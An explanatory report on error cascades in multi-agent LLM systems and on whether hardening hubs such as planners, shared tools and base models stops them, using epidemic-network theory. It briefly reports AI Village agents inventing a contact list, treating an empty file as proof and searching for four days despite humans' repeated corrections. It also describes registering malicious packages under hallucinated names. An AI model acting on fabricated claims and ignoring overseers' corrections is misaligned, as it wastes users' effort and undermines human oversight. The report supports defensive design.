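# Protecting hub components in networks of cooperating AI agents: does it stop cascades of errors?

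## What is a hub in a system of AI agents, and what does protecting it mean?

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task in steps, using software tools and exchanging messages with other agents. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task and usually share components too, such as an agent that hands out the work, a search engine, a project file, or an underlying model. A hub is a component that many more agents depend on than is typical. An error in a hub can reach much of the system, so one low-effort safety measure is to protect only the few hubs. Network science supports this measure for some kinds of spreading, such as the spread of certain diseases. Whether it works for AI agents depends on what "protecting" a component involves and on how errors pass between agents. Sometimes agents fail together even though no error has passed between them.

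### Agents, tools and planners

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop of three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through tools such as web search or a code editor, observes the result, and starts again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back as more text. The context is everything the model receives before it produces its next output, including instructions, earlier messages, search results and files. Other agents can change what a running agent writes or does only by changing its context.

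The planner divides a task among other agents and combines their results. Engineers also call it an orchestrator, supervisor or manager, and they call the agents under it workers or subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which a lead agent analyses the user's question, saves a plan, and creates subagents that search the web in parallel. Each subagent returns its findings to the lead agent, which either creates more subagents or writes up the answer.

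A planner sets up workers as well as sending messages. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models do the planner's job, represents each new worker as four choices, $(r_i, m_i, \tau_i, c_i)$: its role, the model it runs on, the tools it may use, and the context it starts with. The planner makes all four, so a bad choice is in place before the worker produces any output.

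Such systems are still fairly unusual outside software work. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found none that deliberately connected agents across several business functions. Coding tools were the exception, since some already start worker agents to handle subtasks in parallel.

### Drawing the system as a network

A system of agents can be drawn as a network in which each agent is a node and an arrow runs from agent $j$ to agent $i$ whenever the output of $j$ enters the context of $i$. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, record the arrows in a matrix whose entry $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the arrow from $j$ to $i$ exists and 0 if it doesn't. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of network.

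A node's degree is the number of links it has, but the direction of those links also matters. Outgoing links determine how many agents an error can reach directly from that node, and incoming links determine how many agents can pass an error to it. A planner that instructs every worker and reads every report has many of both.

Three layouts come up again and again in the research. Xie and colleagues matched them to six open-source frameworks, which are software kits for building agent systems:

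| Layout | Who reads whom | Directed links among 31 agents | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | One central agent exchanges messages with each of the others | 60 | LangGraph, CrewAI |
| Chain | Each agent reads the one before it | 30 | LangChain, MetaGPT |
| Mesh | Every agent reads every other agent | 930 | AutoGen, CAMEL |

The match is only approximate in places. In MetaGPT, for instance, later agents read several earlier documents, not just the latest one, so its chain has some extra links.

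In this drawing, only the star has a hub. All agents in a mesh have the same degree, so none stands out. But AutoGen produces its mesh by putting every message into one conversation history that every agent reads. If the history is drawn as a node, the mesh becomes a star with the history at its centre. Whether a system has a hub therefore depends partly on which components the drawing includes.

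### Three kinds of hub

The planner is a hub because it sends messages to many agents. Its errors spread as text, so a person can in principle follow them by reading the agents' messages.

Tools and shared records are hubs because many agents consult them. A search tool that agents can only read has arrows going out to them but none coming back, so no agent can corrupt it. A shared record, such as a project file or a common memory, has arrows both ways, so one agent can write a mistake into it and others can pick it up.

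Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with its name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Reid and colleagues stress that the file system carried the error from agent to agent without a message.

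Finally, there is the base model, the trained language model on which many agents run. It has no arrows on the drawing because it produces an agent's output from the agent's context rather than adding text to that context. If 30 agents run on one base model, a flaw in the model is present in all 30 from the start. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls such models critical nodes in the network and warns that the agents built on them share failure modes, security holes and biases. Agents don't get these flaws through messages, so monitoring the messages between them can't stop them from getting the flaws. To show this dependence, the drawing needs another kind of link, one that means "runs on" instead of "reads".

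### The 30-worker example

Suppose a system has one planner and 30 workers. The planner has a two-way link with every worker, so it can send instructions and receive reports. Each worker also has two-way links with $d$ other workers, so it reads their output and they read its output. All 31 agents share one search tool and one base model.

The planner has 60 directed links and the workers have $30d$ among themselves, for a total of $60 + 30d$. With $d = 0$ the system is a star. With $d = 29$ every worker reads every other worker, which gives a full mesh of 930 links. Most of the interesting cases lie between these two and can be explored by varying $d$.

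The planner reads 30 agents, and a worker reads $d + 1$. The planner therefore has 30 times as many links as a worker at $d = 0$, six times as many at $d = 4$, and the same number at $d = 29$. At $d = 29$ it is no longer a hub by degree, though it still assigns the work. All 31 agents depend on both the search tool and the base model, whatever the value of $d$.

The example is larger than most planner-and-worker systems, but not absurdly so. Anthropic's lead agent typically started three to five subagents at a time, and its instructions allowed more than ten for complex research. Early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple question. Those subagents could not coordinate with each other, which is the case $d = 0$. The single base model is a simplification. In one of the set-ups Anthropic tested, the lead agent used one Claude model and the subagents used another, so only the subagents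 shared a model.

### What counts as a cascade

A cascade occurs when one component's error causes errors in others, until much of the system is affected. SC Media reports that OWASP, a software-security organisation, similarly defines a cascade as the amplification of an initial defect into system-wide impact.

Suppose the 31 agents are writing a program that needs pandas, a common Python library for handling tables of data. The planner wrongly states in its instructions that the required dependency is "pandas-v2". (Xie and colleagues use this phrase to illustrate their definitions; it is not a logged incident.) One worker copies the name into the list of packages to install. A second writes code that calls functions it expects the new version to have. A third writes tests that match the second worker's code and so repeat the mistake. The planner reads three consistent reports and tells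 the remaining workers to build on them. Eventually the installation fails, or the program runs and does the wrong thing.

Bad dependencies are a common problem for coding agents. *YUL* (2026), which proposes a check on the packages that coding agents declare, reports that 29% of runs with Anthropic's Opus and 39% with DeepSeek had a dependency that was out of date from the start. These figures count initial errors, not cascades. *PackMonitor* (2026) deals with invalid package names and lists build failures and disrupted deployments among the likely consequences. It also describes an attack in which someone collects the false names that popular models tend to produce, registers malicious packages under them, and waits for an agent to install one.

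Measuring a cascade requires a rule for when an agent has adopted an error. Xie and colleagues count an agent as adopting a false claim if its output states or logically implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action would collapse if the claim were removed from its context. They don't count explicit rejections. Searching the messages for "pandas-v2" could miss the second worker in the example, which may never write the name although its code depends on it. The search could also wrongly count a reviewer who writes the name in order to reject it.

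They then average over the agents. If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the error at round $t$, the coverage of the whole system is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t).$$

The outcome is called false consensus when $S(t)$ stays above a chosen level for several rounds. This level defines what counts as "much of the system". If it is set at one half, a cascade in the example involves at least 16 of the 31 agents. The level is arbitrary and varies between studies.

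Coverage counts agents, but the harm usually comes from actions, such as installing a package, deleting a file or making a payment. An error can also move from one channel to another as it spreads. *CASPIAN* (2026), a method for detecting cascades while agents are running, tracks influence through messages, memory and tool use together. It accounts for both cascades that happen within one turn and those that build up over many.

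### Four ways for a failure to reach many agents

In simple contagion, one contact can be enough to transmit the error. Xie and colleagues model each upstream agent that holds the error as making one independent attempt per round, which succeeds with probability $\beta$. An agent that reads $k$ such agents adopts the error in that round with probability

$$1 - (1-\beta)^k.$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, the chance that the error spreads is 30% with one contact, 51% with two and about 66% with three. Each additional contact raises the chance by less than the one before.

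In complex contagion, by contrast, a single contact does little, and the agent usually adopts a claim only after several contacts have repeated it. The agent's adoption threshold is the number or fraction of contacts that must hold the error before adoption becomes more likely than not. In the example with $d = 4$, a worker reads five agents (the planner and four peers), so a threshold of two fifths means two of them must hold the error. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* describes unsupported claims gaining confidence through repeated exposure, which sounds like complex contagion, but repetition also raises the chance of adoption under simple contagion. The way to distinguish them is to check whether the second contact raises that chance more than the first did.

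In a common-cause failure, agents fail together because they share a dependency, not because one passes an error to another. For example, the base model may tend to write "pandas-v2" when a prompt mentions a recent version of pandas, so 20 workers write it independently. Or the search tool may return the same outdated page to every agent. The final outputs can look just like those of contagion, with the same wrong line in 20 files.

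Experimenters can separate errors that agents get from a shared source from errors that agents pass to each other by controlling where the error enters. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare "common exposure", in which every agent that receives the shared input gets the same error, with "localized exposure", in which only one agent gets it and it can spread further only through the links between agents. Outside the laboratory, the two can easily occur together. For example, a flaw in a base model can cause an error in five worker agents, which then pass it to the rest.

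An overloaded component receives more work than it can handle. It slows down or stops, and the agents that depend on it stop too, even if no agent has made a false claim. Suppose the search tool can serve 60 queries at once and each of the 30 workers sends three. The tool gets 90 queries, 30 of them time out, the workers send those again, and the queue grows. Too much text can overload a planner. Anthropic's lead agent had a context limit of 200,000 tokens (word fragments), and the system cut off any text beyond it. Thirty reports of 7,000 tokens each would exceed that limit by 10,000 tokens.

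### What hardening can mean

Network theorists often use immune nodes, which never adopt an error or pass one on. No real planner is immune, but it can be hardened. Hardening is any measure that makes a component less likely to adopt, produce or pass on errors. Engineers use at least four different measures, and a system can have one without the others.

One is to make the hub itself resist errors. For a planner, this could mean a more reliable model, an instruction to ask for missing information instead of guessing, or routine checks of key facts against an outside source, which Reid and colleagues call external re-grounding. In the formula above, this lowers $\beta$ on the arrows into the planner, or raises the planner's threshold if the contagion is complex. It addresses both sorts of contagion wherever they have to pass through the hub. The equivalent for a base model is to correct it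 or choose a better one, which addresses common cause. None of these measures addresses overload.

Another way to protect a hub is to check what passes through it, so that its errors don't reach other agents even though the hub may still be wrong. A simple version is a structured handoff, in which agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text, so that software can reject a message with an empty or impossible field. Xie and colleagues built a more ambitious version that sits between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict it to the sender with the evidence. In one setting, which is close to pure hub protection, the system fully verifies the remaining uncertain claims only when they come from a hub, such as an agent that summarises or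 decides.

These checks address contagion. They can also catch a common-cause error that appears in a message if the checker doesn't share the flaw. A checker that runs on the same base model may well share it. The checks are somewhat counterproductive against overload because they add work.

A backup is a second planner, search tool or model that takes over when the original fails. It suits overload and plain breakdown if it can carry the load that moves to it. It helps against common cause only to the extent that it differs from the original, because a second copy of the same base model has the same flaw. Reid and colleagues recommend a mix of models for this reason, though they note that the AI Village agents already came from different companies when the phantom contact list spread among them. Backups are weak against contagion, because a second planner that reads the same 30 reports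 can adopt the same error from them. Restoring an earlier saved state suits contagion better, if someone notices the error and knows when it arrived.

The last measure is to limit the hub's authority. The planner might be allowed to propose packages but not install them, or workers might receive only the permissions their own subtask requires. Reid and colleagues also suggest checking authorisation again at every privileged action, and capping the number of subagents and the rate of calls to outside services. The caps address overload directly. Narrower permissions don't correct the false claim, and all 31 agents may still adopt it, but the permissions can stop agents from acting on it, whether it arrived by contagion or from a common cause.

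## What does network science show about protecting the best-connected nodes?

In the early 2000s, physicists interested in diseases and computer viruses made the case for protecting hubs. They studied simple contagion on networks where a few nodes have far more links than the rest. On such networks, immunising the best-connected nodes can end an infection that would survive if most nodes, chosen at random, were immunised instead. How many hubs this takes depends on how easily the infection spreads. The benefit also shrinks as the remaining nodes gain links to each other, which matters for agents that read each other's work.

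### Why uneven networks have almost no spreading threshold

In the standard epidemic model, called SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible), an infected node passes the infection to each healthy neighbour at rate $\beta$ and recovers at rate $\delta$, after which it can catch the infection again. This model roughly fits an agent that adopts a false claim, drops it after a check, and later picks it up again from another agent's report. Whether the infection survives depends on the spreading rate, $\lambda = \beta/\delta$.

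Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, describe an early case of errors spreading between computers. The servers that match computer names to Internet addresses keep copies of each other's tables. A server with a corrupted table sends wrong addresses to users and other servers, and recovers when it gets an update from a server with a correct table.

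Suppose first that every node has about the same degree, $\langle k \rangle$. Early on, an infected node infects about $\lambda\langle k \rangle$ others before it recovers, so the infection survives only if $\lambda$ exceeds $1/\langle k \rangle$. This is the spreading threshold. *Immunization of complex networks*, by the same two physicists, gives the threshold for uneven degrees as

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\langle k \rangle}{\langle k^2 \rangle},$$

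where $\langle k^2 \rangle$ is the average of the squared degrees. The square appears because a hub's links matter twice. They give it more neighbours to catch the infection from, and more neighbours to pass it to.

For example, in a network of 1,000 nodes where 990 have four links each and ten have 200 each, the average degree is about 6. If every node had about six links, the threshold would be about 0.17. Here the average squared degree is 416, almost all of it from the ten best-connected nodes, so the threshold is about 0.014, or about a twelfth as high.

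In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with $k$ links falls off as a power of $k$, roughly $k^{-\gamma}$. If $\gamma$ is between 2 and 3, $\langle k^2 \rangle$ keeps growing as the network grows, and the threshold tends to zero, though it can fall slowly. The Barabási–Albert network, a common test case, grows one node at a time. Each new node brings $m$ links and tends to attach them to nodes that already have many. With $m = 3$ and a million nodes, the formula still gives a threshold of about 0.05. The claim that there is "no threshold" therefore applies to very large networks and means little for 31 agents.

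Random protection does badly on these networks. Immunising a random fraction $g$ of the nodes has the same effect as lowering the spreading rate from $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1-g)$. In the 1,000-node example with $\lambda = 0.25$, this has to fall below 0.014, which takes about 94% of the nodes. Immunising just the ten hubs removes a third of all link ends and raises the threshold to about 0.33, so 1% of the nodes is enough. (This is an extreme case, since each hub has 50 times as many links as an ordinary node.)

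Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani checked the theory with simulations at $\lambda = 0.25$. On an even network, immunising about 38.5% of nodes at random ended the infection, close to the predicted 36%. On a large enough Barabási–Albert network, random immunisation would end the infection only if it covered every node. On a real map of part of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, immunising a random quarter of them left more than half of the infection in place. On the even network, choosing the best-connected nodes was no better than choosing at random, because no node had far more connections than the others.

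### How many hubs have to be immune?

For a Barabási–Albert network, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derive the fraction of nodes that must be immune if one starts with the best-connected:

$$g_c \simeq \exp\left(-\frac{2}{m\lambda}\right).$$

Here $g_c$ is the smallest fraction that ends the infection, $m$ is the number of links each new node adds (and so the smallest degree in the network), and $\lambda$ is the spreading rate. The fraction rises steeply with $\lambda$. For $m = 3$, it is about 0.13% at $\lambda = 0.1$, 7% at $\lambda = 0.25$ and 26% at $\lambda = 0.5$.

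The simulations also used $m = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, and they gave about 16%, more than twice the 7% from the formula. A small part of the gap arises because the formula assumes that the least-connected immune node still has a very large degree. Dropping that assumption raises the prediction to about 8%. The rest is probably partly due to the theory averaging over all nodes of the same degree and ignoring which nodes they are actually connected to. It is probably also due to error in the 16%, which the physicists estimated by extending a straight line from the last simulated points down to zero infection.

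Immunising 16% of nodes is far better than immunising everyone, but the cut-off for immunity then falls at about 7.5 links, in a network where the average node has 6. Most of the nodes just above that cut-off aren't hubs in any ordinary sense. Together the immune nodes hold around 40% of all link ends. In a system of 31 agents, 16% would be five agents. Protecting a tiny number of hubs is therefore enough when the infection spreads weakly or the hubs are extreme, but not at $\lambda = 0.25$ on this standard test network.

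### Cures that merely favour hubs

Immunity is a strong requirement, and so is a complete list of hubs. Dezső and Barabási, in *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, relaxed both. In their model nobody becomes immune. Infected nodes get cures that work once, and a node with $k$ links gets them at a rate proportional to $k^\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ every infected node has the same chance of a cure. As $\alpha$ rises, the cures go more and more to hubs, although some hubs still miss out and some minor nodes get treated. For the Barabási–Albert network the threshold becomes

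$$\lambda_c = \alpha\, m^{\alpha - 1}.$$

This is zero at $\alpha = 0$ and positive for any $\alpha > 0$, so even a slight bias towards hubs restores a threshold. With $m = 3$ it is about 0.11 at $\alpha = 0.25$, 0.29 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1 at $\alpha = 1$. Simulations on 10,000 nodes agreed closely.

These numbers somewhat overstate the benefit of targeting hubs. Dezső and Barabási hold the basic cure rate fixed while they raise $\alpha$, so every node with more than one link gets cured faster, and hubs gain the most. Part of the improvement therefore comes from extra treatment capacity rather than better targeting. However, they also show that the number of cures used falls quickly as $\alpha$ rises, because fewer nodes are infected at any time.

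For agents, the nearest equivalent to a biased cure is checking the planner's beliefs against an outside source more often than the workers' beliefs. The result suggests that such checks can help even if they are imperfect and miss some hubs. How much they help in a small system depends on how its agents are linked.

### A criterion for early growth

Xie and colleagues derive a criterion that uses those links. Recall that $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ holds the error at round $t$, and that $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$. They write the next round as

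$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1 - \prod_j \bigl(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term covers an agent that already held the error and didn't drop it. The second covers an agent that didn't hold the error but adopted it from at least one agent it reads.

Soon after the error appears, every $s_i$ is small. Almost all agents are then still free of the error, so $1 - s_i$ is close to 1. Two sources rarely succeed at once, so the square bracket is close to $\beta\sum_j a_{ij}s_j$. With $A$ for the matrix of links and $I$ for the identity matrix, this leaves

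$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr]\,\mathbf{s}(t).$$

Each round multiplies the list of probabilities by the same matrix. After a few rounds, the list typically grows or shrinks by a steady factor, which is the largest eigenvalue of that matrix, $(1-\delta) + \beta\rho(A)$. The quantity $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of the network. The error grows if the factor exceeds 1, which means

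$$\beta\rho(A) > \delta.$$

The spectral radius, $\rho(A)$, is roughly the factor by which the number of routes an error could take through the network grows with each extra step. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains the same threshold by adding up infection paths, and shows that the spectral radius cannot exceed the largest degree.

### What an immune planner does for 30 workers

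In the 30-worker example, each worker exchanges messages with the planner and $d$ other workers. All the workers are in the same position, so the largest eigenvalue needs only two numbers, $x$ for the planner and $y$ for each worker. They satisfy $\rho x = 30y$ and $\rho y = x + dy$. Eliminating $x$ and $y$ gives $\rho^2 - d\rho - 30 = 0$, and so

$$\rho = \frac{d + \sqrt{d^2 + 120}}{2}.$$

An immune planner drops out of the network. Only the workers' links to each other remain, and $\rho = d$.

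| Other workers each worker reads ($d$) | $\rho$ with an ordinary planner | $\rho$ with an immune planner | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 2 | 70% |
| 6 | 9.2 | 6 | 35% |
| 29 | 30 | 29 | 3% |

At $d = 0$, the workers don't talk to each other, so errors grow by passing back and forth between them and the planner. The planner passes an error to 30 workers, and each of them can pass it back, so the number of routes grows 30-fold every two rounds, or by an average factor of $\sqrt{30}$ (about 5.5) per round. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) analyzes a single hub added to a random network, where the growth rate also rises roughly with the square root of the hub's degree. When the workers talk among themselves, errors can spread without going through the planner, so protecting the planner helps less.

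Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, so that an error grows if $\rho$ is above 5. These values are illustrative, and Xie and colleagues estimated from their fits that $\delta$ is close to zero. With an ordinary planner, the error grows in every row of the table. An immune planner prevents this at $d = 0$ and $d = 2$, but at $d = 6$ the error still grows among the workers.

For a planner that is hardened but not immune, one can use a condition from *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014) for nodes that recover at different rates: the infection dies out if the largest eigenvalue of $\beta A - \mathrm{diag}(\delta_i)$ has no positive real part. For the example, this means the planner's recovery rate must be at least

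$$\delta_P = \frac{30\beta^2}{\delta - \beta d},$$

provided that $\beta d$ is below $\delta$. With the numbers above, the planner needs a rate of 0.6 at $d = 0$ and 1.0 at $d = 2$. A rate of 1.0 means that it drops the error after every single round. At $d = 4$ it would need 3.0, which is impossible for a probability per round. Quick correction isn't enough there, because the planner keeps picking the error up again.

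The alternative is to make the planner less likely to adopt the error. The same calculation shows that its adoption probability per contact would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.083 at $d = 0$. It would have to halve to 0.05 when each worker reads two others ($d = 2$), and fall to about 0.017, a sixth of its original value, when each reads four ($d = 4$). Above $d = 5$, no reduction in this probability meets the criterion.

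Large networks also differ in which part sets the threshold, according to work reviewed in *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015). In some scale-free networks, the largest hub and its direct neighbours keep the infection going. In others, where $\gamma$ is below 2.5, the most densely interlinked set of nodes does. Protecting the largest hub should therefore move the threshold much more in the first kind of network.

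### Growth is different from reach

The criterion $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$ concerns whether a small error multiplies, so it can miss errors that are only passed along. A chain of agents has no loops, so its spectral radius is zero and the criterion never predicts growth, but a mistake by the first agent can reach the last. Likewise, an ordinary planner at $d = 0$ can pass a false claim to all 30 workers in one round, whatever the eigenvalue.

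The echo also requires agents to readopt errors they have dropped. If a corrected agent stays corrected, the planner cannot catch the error a second time from its workers. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues note that in the SIR model from epidemiology, where recovery is permanent, the largest hub cannot set off a lasting epidemic in a large network by itself. The threshold then always depends on the densely linked core. In a small star, though, an error may do all the harm that matters in one pass through the planner.

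The criterion can also err in the other direction. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) shows that $1/\rho(A)$ is a lower bound on the true threshold, and that it is less accurate for a star than for a full mesh. In *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models*, Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi (2016) note that an infection is sure to die out quickly below the bound but may also do so above it, as it can in a star. The fall from 5.5 to 0 therefore probably overstates what an immune planner achieves more than any other row in the table does.

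In small systems, chance also makes the threshold less sharp. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated errors among 32 agents of equal degree and counted a cascade when at least seven agents had passed the error on. Their growth ratio is much like $\beta\rho(A)/\delta$ and has a threshold of 1. Cascades occurred in 4.6% of runs at a ratio of 0.64, in about 20% at 1.2, and in 58% at 2.4. So cascades are much less likely when the ratio is below 1 but can still occur, and reducing the ratio helps even if it stays above 1.

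### When each node can reach only a few others

The results so far assume that a node with more links spreads more. But a hub with limited time or capacity may contact only a fixed number of neighbours per step, however many it has. Niu and colleagues prove that if each agent splits the same total influence among the agents that read it, and all agents are equally susceptible, the early growth ratio is the same for every layout in which each agent has at least one reader. Adding links then weakens each link by just enough to offset the larger number of links.

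For an infection spreading with $A$ contacts per step ($A$ is a number here, not the link matrix), Yang, Ren and colleagues, in *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity*, find a threshold of $1/A$ whatever the degrees. Random immunisation becomes workable as a result. In their simulations of 2,000 nodes with two contacts per step and $\lambda = 0.8$, the fractions needed were:

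| Network | Random | Proportional to degree | Best-connected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even degrees | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Barabási–Albert | 35% | 14% | 7% |

Protecting the best-connected nodes still works best by a wide margin on the uneven network. A hub no longer sends more contacts than other nodes, but it still receives more, so an immune hub absorbs contacts that would otherwise have infected a node.

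Zhou, Liu and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity*. They immunised only the top 0.1% to 1% of nodes and measured how fast an infection without recovery spread. In the ordinary model, immunising even 0.1% slowed the spread sharply, but with a fixed number of contacts the slowdown was slight. The two studies are compatible, since they measure different things and Yang and colleagues immunised many more nodes. Together they suggest that hubs remain the best targets under fixed contacts, but that immunising very few of them achieves little.

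In the 30-worker example, suppose each agent splits a fixed amount of influence equally among its readers, and anything sent to an immune planner is wasted. Making the planner immune then cuts early growth by a fraction $1/(d+1)$, which is 100% at $d = 0$, 33% at $d = 2$ and 14% at $d = 6$. With full-strength links, the cuts were 100%, 70% and 35%. Which assumption fits better depends on the system. A planner that broadcasts is close to the ordinary model, because software can copy one message to 30 workers with almost no extra work. A planner that must write a separate instruction for each worker, under a cap on its total output, is closer to the fixed-contact model.

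### Nodes that bridge groups

Choosing nodes by degree can also protect the wrong ones. Suppose the 30 workers form three teams of ten, and each worker reads all nine teammates, which gives it nine links. One worker also exchanges messages with two members of another team, so it has eleven. If the planner is immune, this worker is the only route between those two teams, although its degree is only slightly higher than the other workers'.

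*Global efficiency of local immunization on complex networks* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2012) compared four measures for choosing which nodes to remove first from 17 real networks: degree, the number of groups a node belongs to, its depth in the densely linked core, and the number of shortest paths that run through it. In a network of people who exchange encrypted messages, removing the nodes with the highest degree worked best when the infection could barely spread. Such an infection uses only a few links, so it makes sense to remove as many links as possible. At higher transmission rates, removing the nodes that belonged to the most groups worked better, because many of a hub's links inside one group lead to nodes that are already infected.

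Removing core nodes did poorly at limiting the spread of infection. Core nodes are the most likely to be infected, but the infection has many other paths around any one of them. In a network of agents, the component that most often holds an error may therefore be a poor one to protect if its neighbours can all get the same error from each other.

Degree is still useful for choosing which nodes to protect in networks with groups. *Optimal Strategies to Contain and Prevent the Spread of Diseases* (2026) simulated outbreaks on networks with several layers of contacts, each divided into groups. It immunised 20% of the nodes, which is again more than a few. Choosing those with the highest degree made outbreaks more than ten times smaller than choosing at random, at least when the groups in different layers largely coincided. Two more elaborate rankings gave reductions of the same order.

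### Finding hubs without a full map

Protecting the best-connected nodes requires knowing which they are. In *Immunization Strategies in Networks with Missing Data*, Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020) measured how immunisation suffers when some nodes are unknown. They generated networks of 1,000 nodes that resembled a real network of people at risk of HIV in Colorado Springs, hid some of the nodes, chose which of the remaining nodes to immunise, and then simulated outbreaks on the full network. Without immunisation, the average outbreak reached 58% of the nodes.

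| Immune nodes, chosen by degree | Outbreak with a full map | Outbreak with 80% of nodes missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 26% |
| 10% | 4% | 24% |

Choosing nodes with even the very poor map worked better than choosing at random, but immunizing more nodes then helped little. Doubling the number of immune nodes cut the outbreak from 17% to 4% with a full map, but only from 26% to 24% with the poor one. Choosing by degree helped less on networks modelled on school friendships, where degrees are more even. With 10% of nodes immune and 40% missing, choosing by degree beat random choice by 5 percentage points on the school networks, compared with 14 on the Colorado Springs networks.

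The operator of an agent system usually knows which agents exist, but is more likely to miss some of the links between them. A map drawn from message logs would have left out the shared file system that carried the phantom contact list in the AI Village. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues found that rankings by degree change less than rankings by shortest paths when links are missing at random. When a map omits a whole channel, however, the links aren't missing at random, and the omission could hide the main hub.

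In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed acquaintance immunisation, which does not require a map of the network. The method picks a node at random, then immunises one of its neighbours, also chosen at random. A node with many links is a neighbour of many other nodes, so the method tends to find hubs without anyone counting links. In the 1,000-node network described earlier, a random node is one of the ten hubs 1% of the time, while a random neighbour of a random node is a hub about a third of the time, if the links are otherwise random.

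Acquaintance immunisation picks nodes at random and immunises a neighbour that each one names. Cohen and colleagues calculate that immunising around 25% of nodes this way ends an infection on scale-free networks where random immunisation needs nearly all of them. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) gives a similar figure of 20–25%, and describes the method as less efficient than choosing hubs directly. Fewer nodes need immunising if only those named by at least two others are chosen. In tests by Rosenblatt and colleagues, versions of acquaintance immunisation overtook choice by degree only when between 50% and 80% of the nodes were missing from the starting list. One version improved slightly as the list got worse, because the people it questioned kept adding names to it.

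An operator could do something similar with agents by sampling outputs and tracing each one to a single source, such as a message, file or tool. In the 30-worker example with $d = 4$, picking one of the 31 agents at random finds the planner 3% of the time, while picking an agent and then one of the agents it reads finds the planner 19% of the time. If the trace includes files and tools, it can also reveal a shared record missing from the map.

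## Do agent systems have such hubs, and how far do errors spread from them?

On public platforms, links between agents and tools are very unevenly distributed, so hubs exist. The experiments that track errors from agent to agent use much smaller systems, usually with three to eight agents. In these, an error that starts at the hub reaches far more agents than one that starts elsewhere. The fitted models suggest that agents rarely drop an error once they have adopted it, which changes what protection has to achieve.

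### Tool servers and their hosts

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, to any agent that connects to it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 public tools on 19,388 servers. Servers published by registered companies, such as Stripe and Google, hold about 5% of the tools but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Stein warns that downloads measure installations, not how often agents call the tools, and download figures exist for only a fifth of the servers.

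Tools that can change something outside the agent, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months to February 2026. More of the popular tools can therefore pass one agent's error to others, as a shared file can.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that 81% of 341 client programs, which connect models to servers, kept a connection to just one server, so each of those clients gets all its MCP tools from that server. Of the 8,060 servers in the study, 93% are written in JavaScript or Python, and a flaw in one popular library for either language could affect thousands of them.

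Many servers also share a host. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to reach 179 remote servers and got through to 76, 65 of which were on Cloudflare's network. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, is 0.736 out of a maximum of 1. Sohail cites US antitrust guidelines that count anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated.

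The sample inflates this figure. Of the 76 servers, 56 came from Smithery, a commercial directory, and all ran on Smithery's domain. If all 56 use Cloudflare, which seems likely, then only 9 of the other 20 do, and the index for those 20 is about 0.28, just above the threshold.

An outage at Cloudflare would cut many agents off from their tools at once, but it wouldn't give them false information. The three studies show that a few suppliers dominate, which makes shared dependencies likely. None of them counts how many agents in one working system use the same server, which determines whether that server is a hub of the system.

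### A social network of 40,000 agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network on which AI agents write the posts and comments. For *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million comments from 39,924 agents. The median agent had received comments from 6 others, and the most popular from 1,031. Activity was even more uneven, with the median agent writing one comment and a single agent writing about 121,000, or 8% of the total.

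The number of commenters per agent roughly follows a power law with an exponent of about 1.5, although the fit is imperfect. This distribution is more uneven than that of a scale-free network with an exponent between 2 and 3. A densely connected core of 343 agents, or 0.9% of the total, keeps much of the network connected.

Sodano and colleagues then deleted agents from the map and measured the largest group that remained connected, as a share of its original size.

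| Agents removed | At random | Most commented-on first | Most active commenters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
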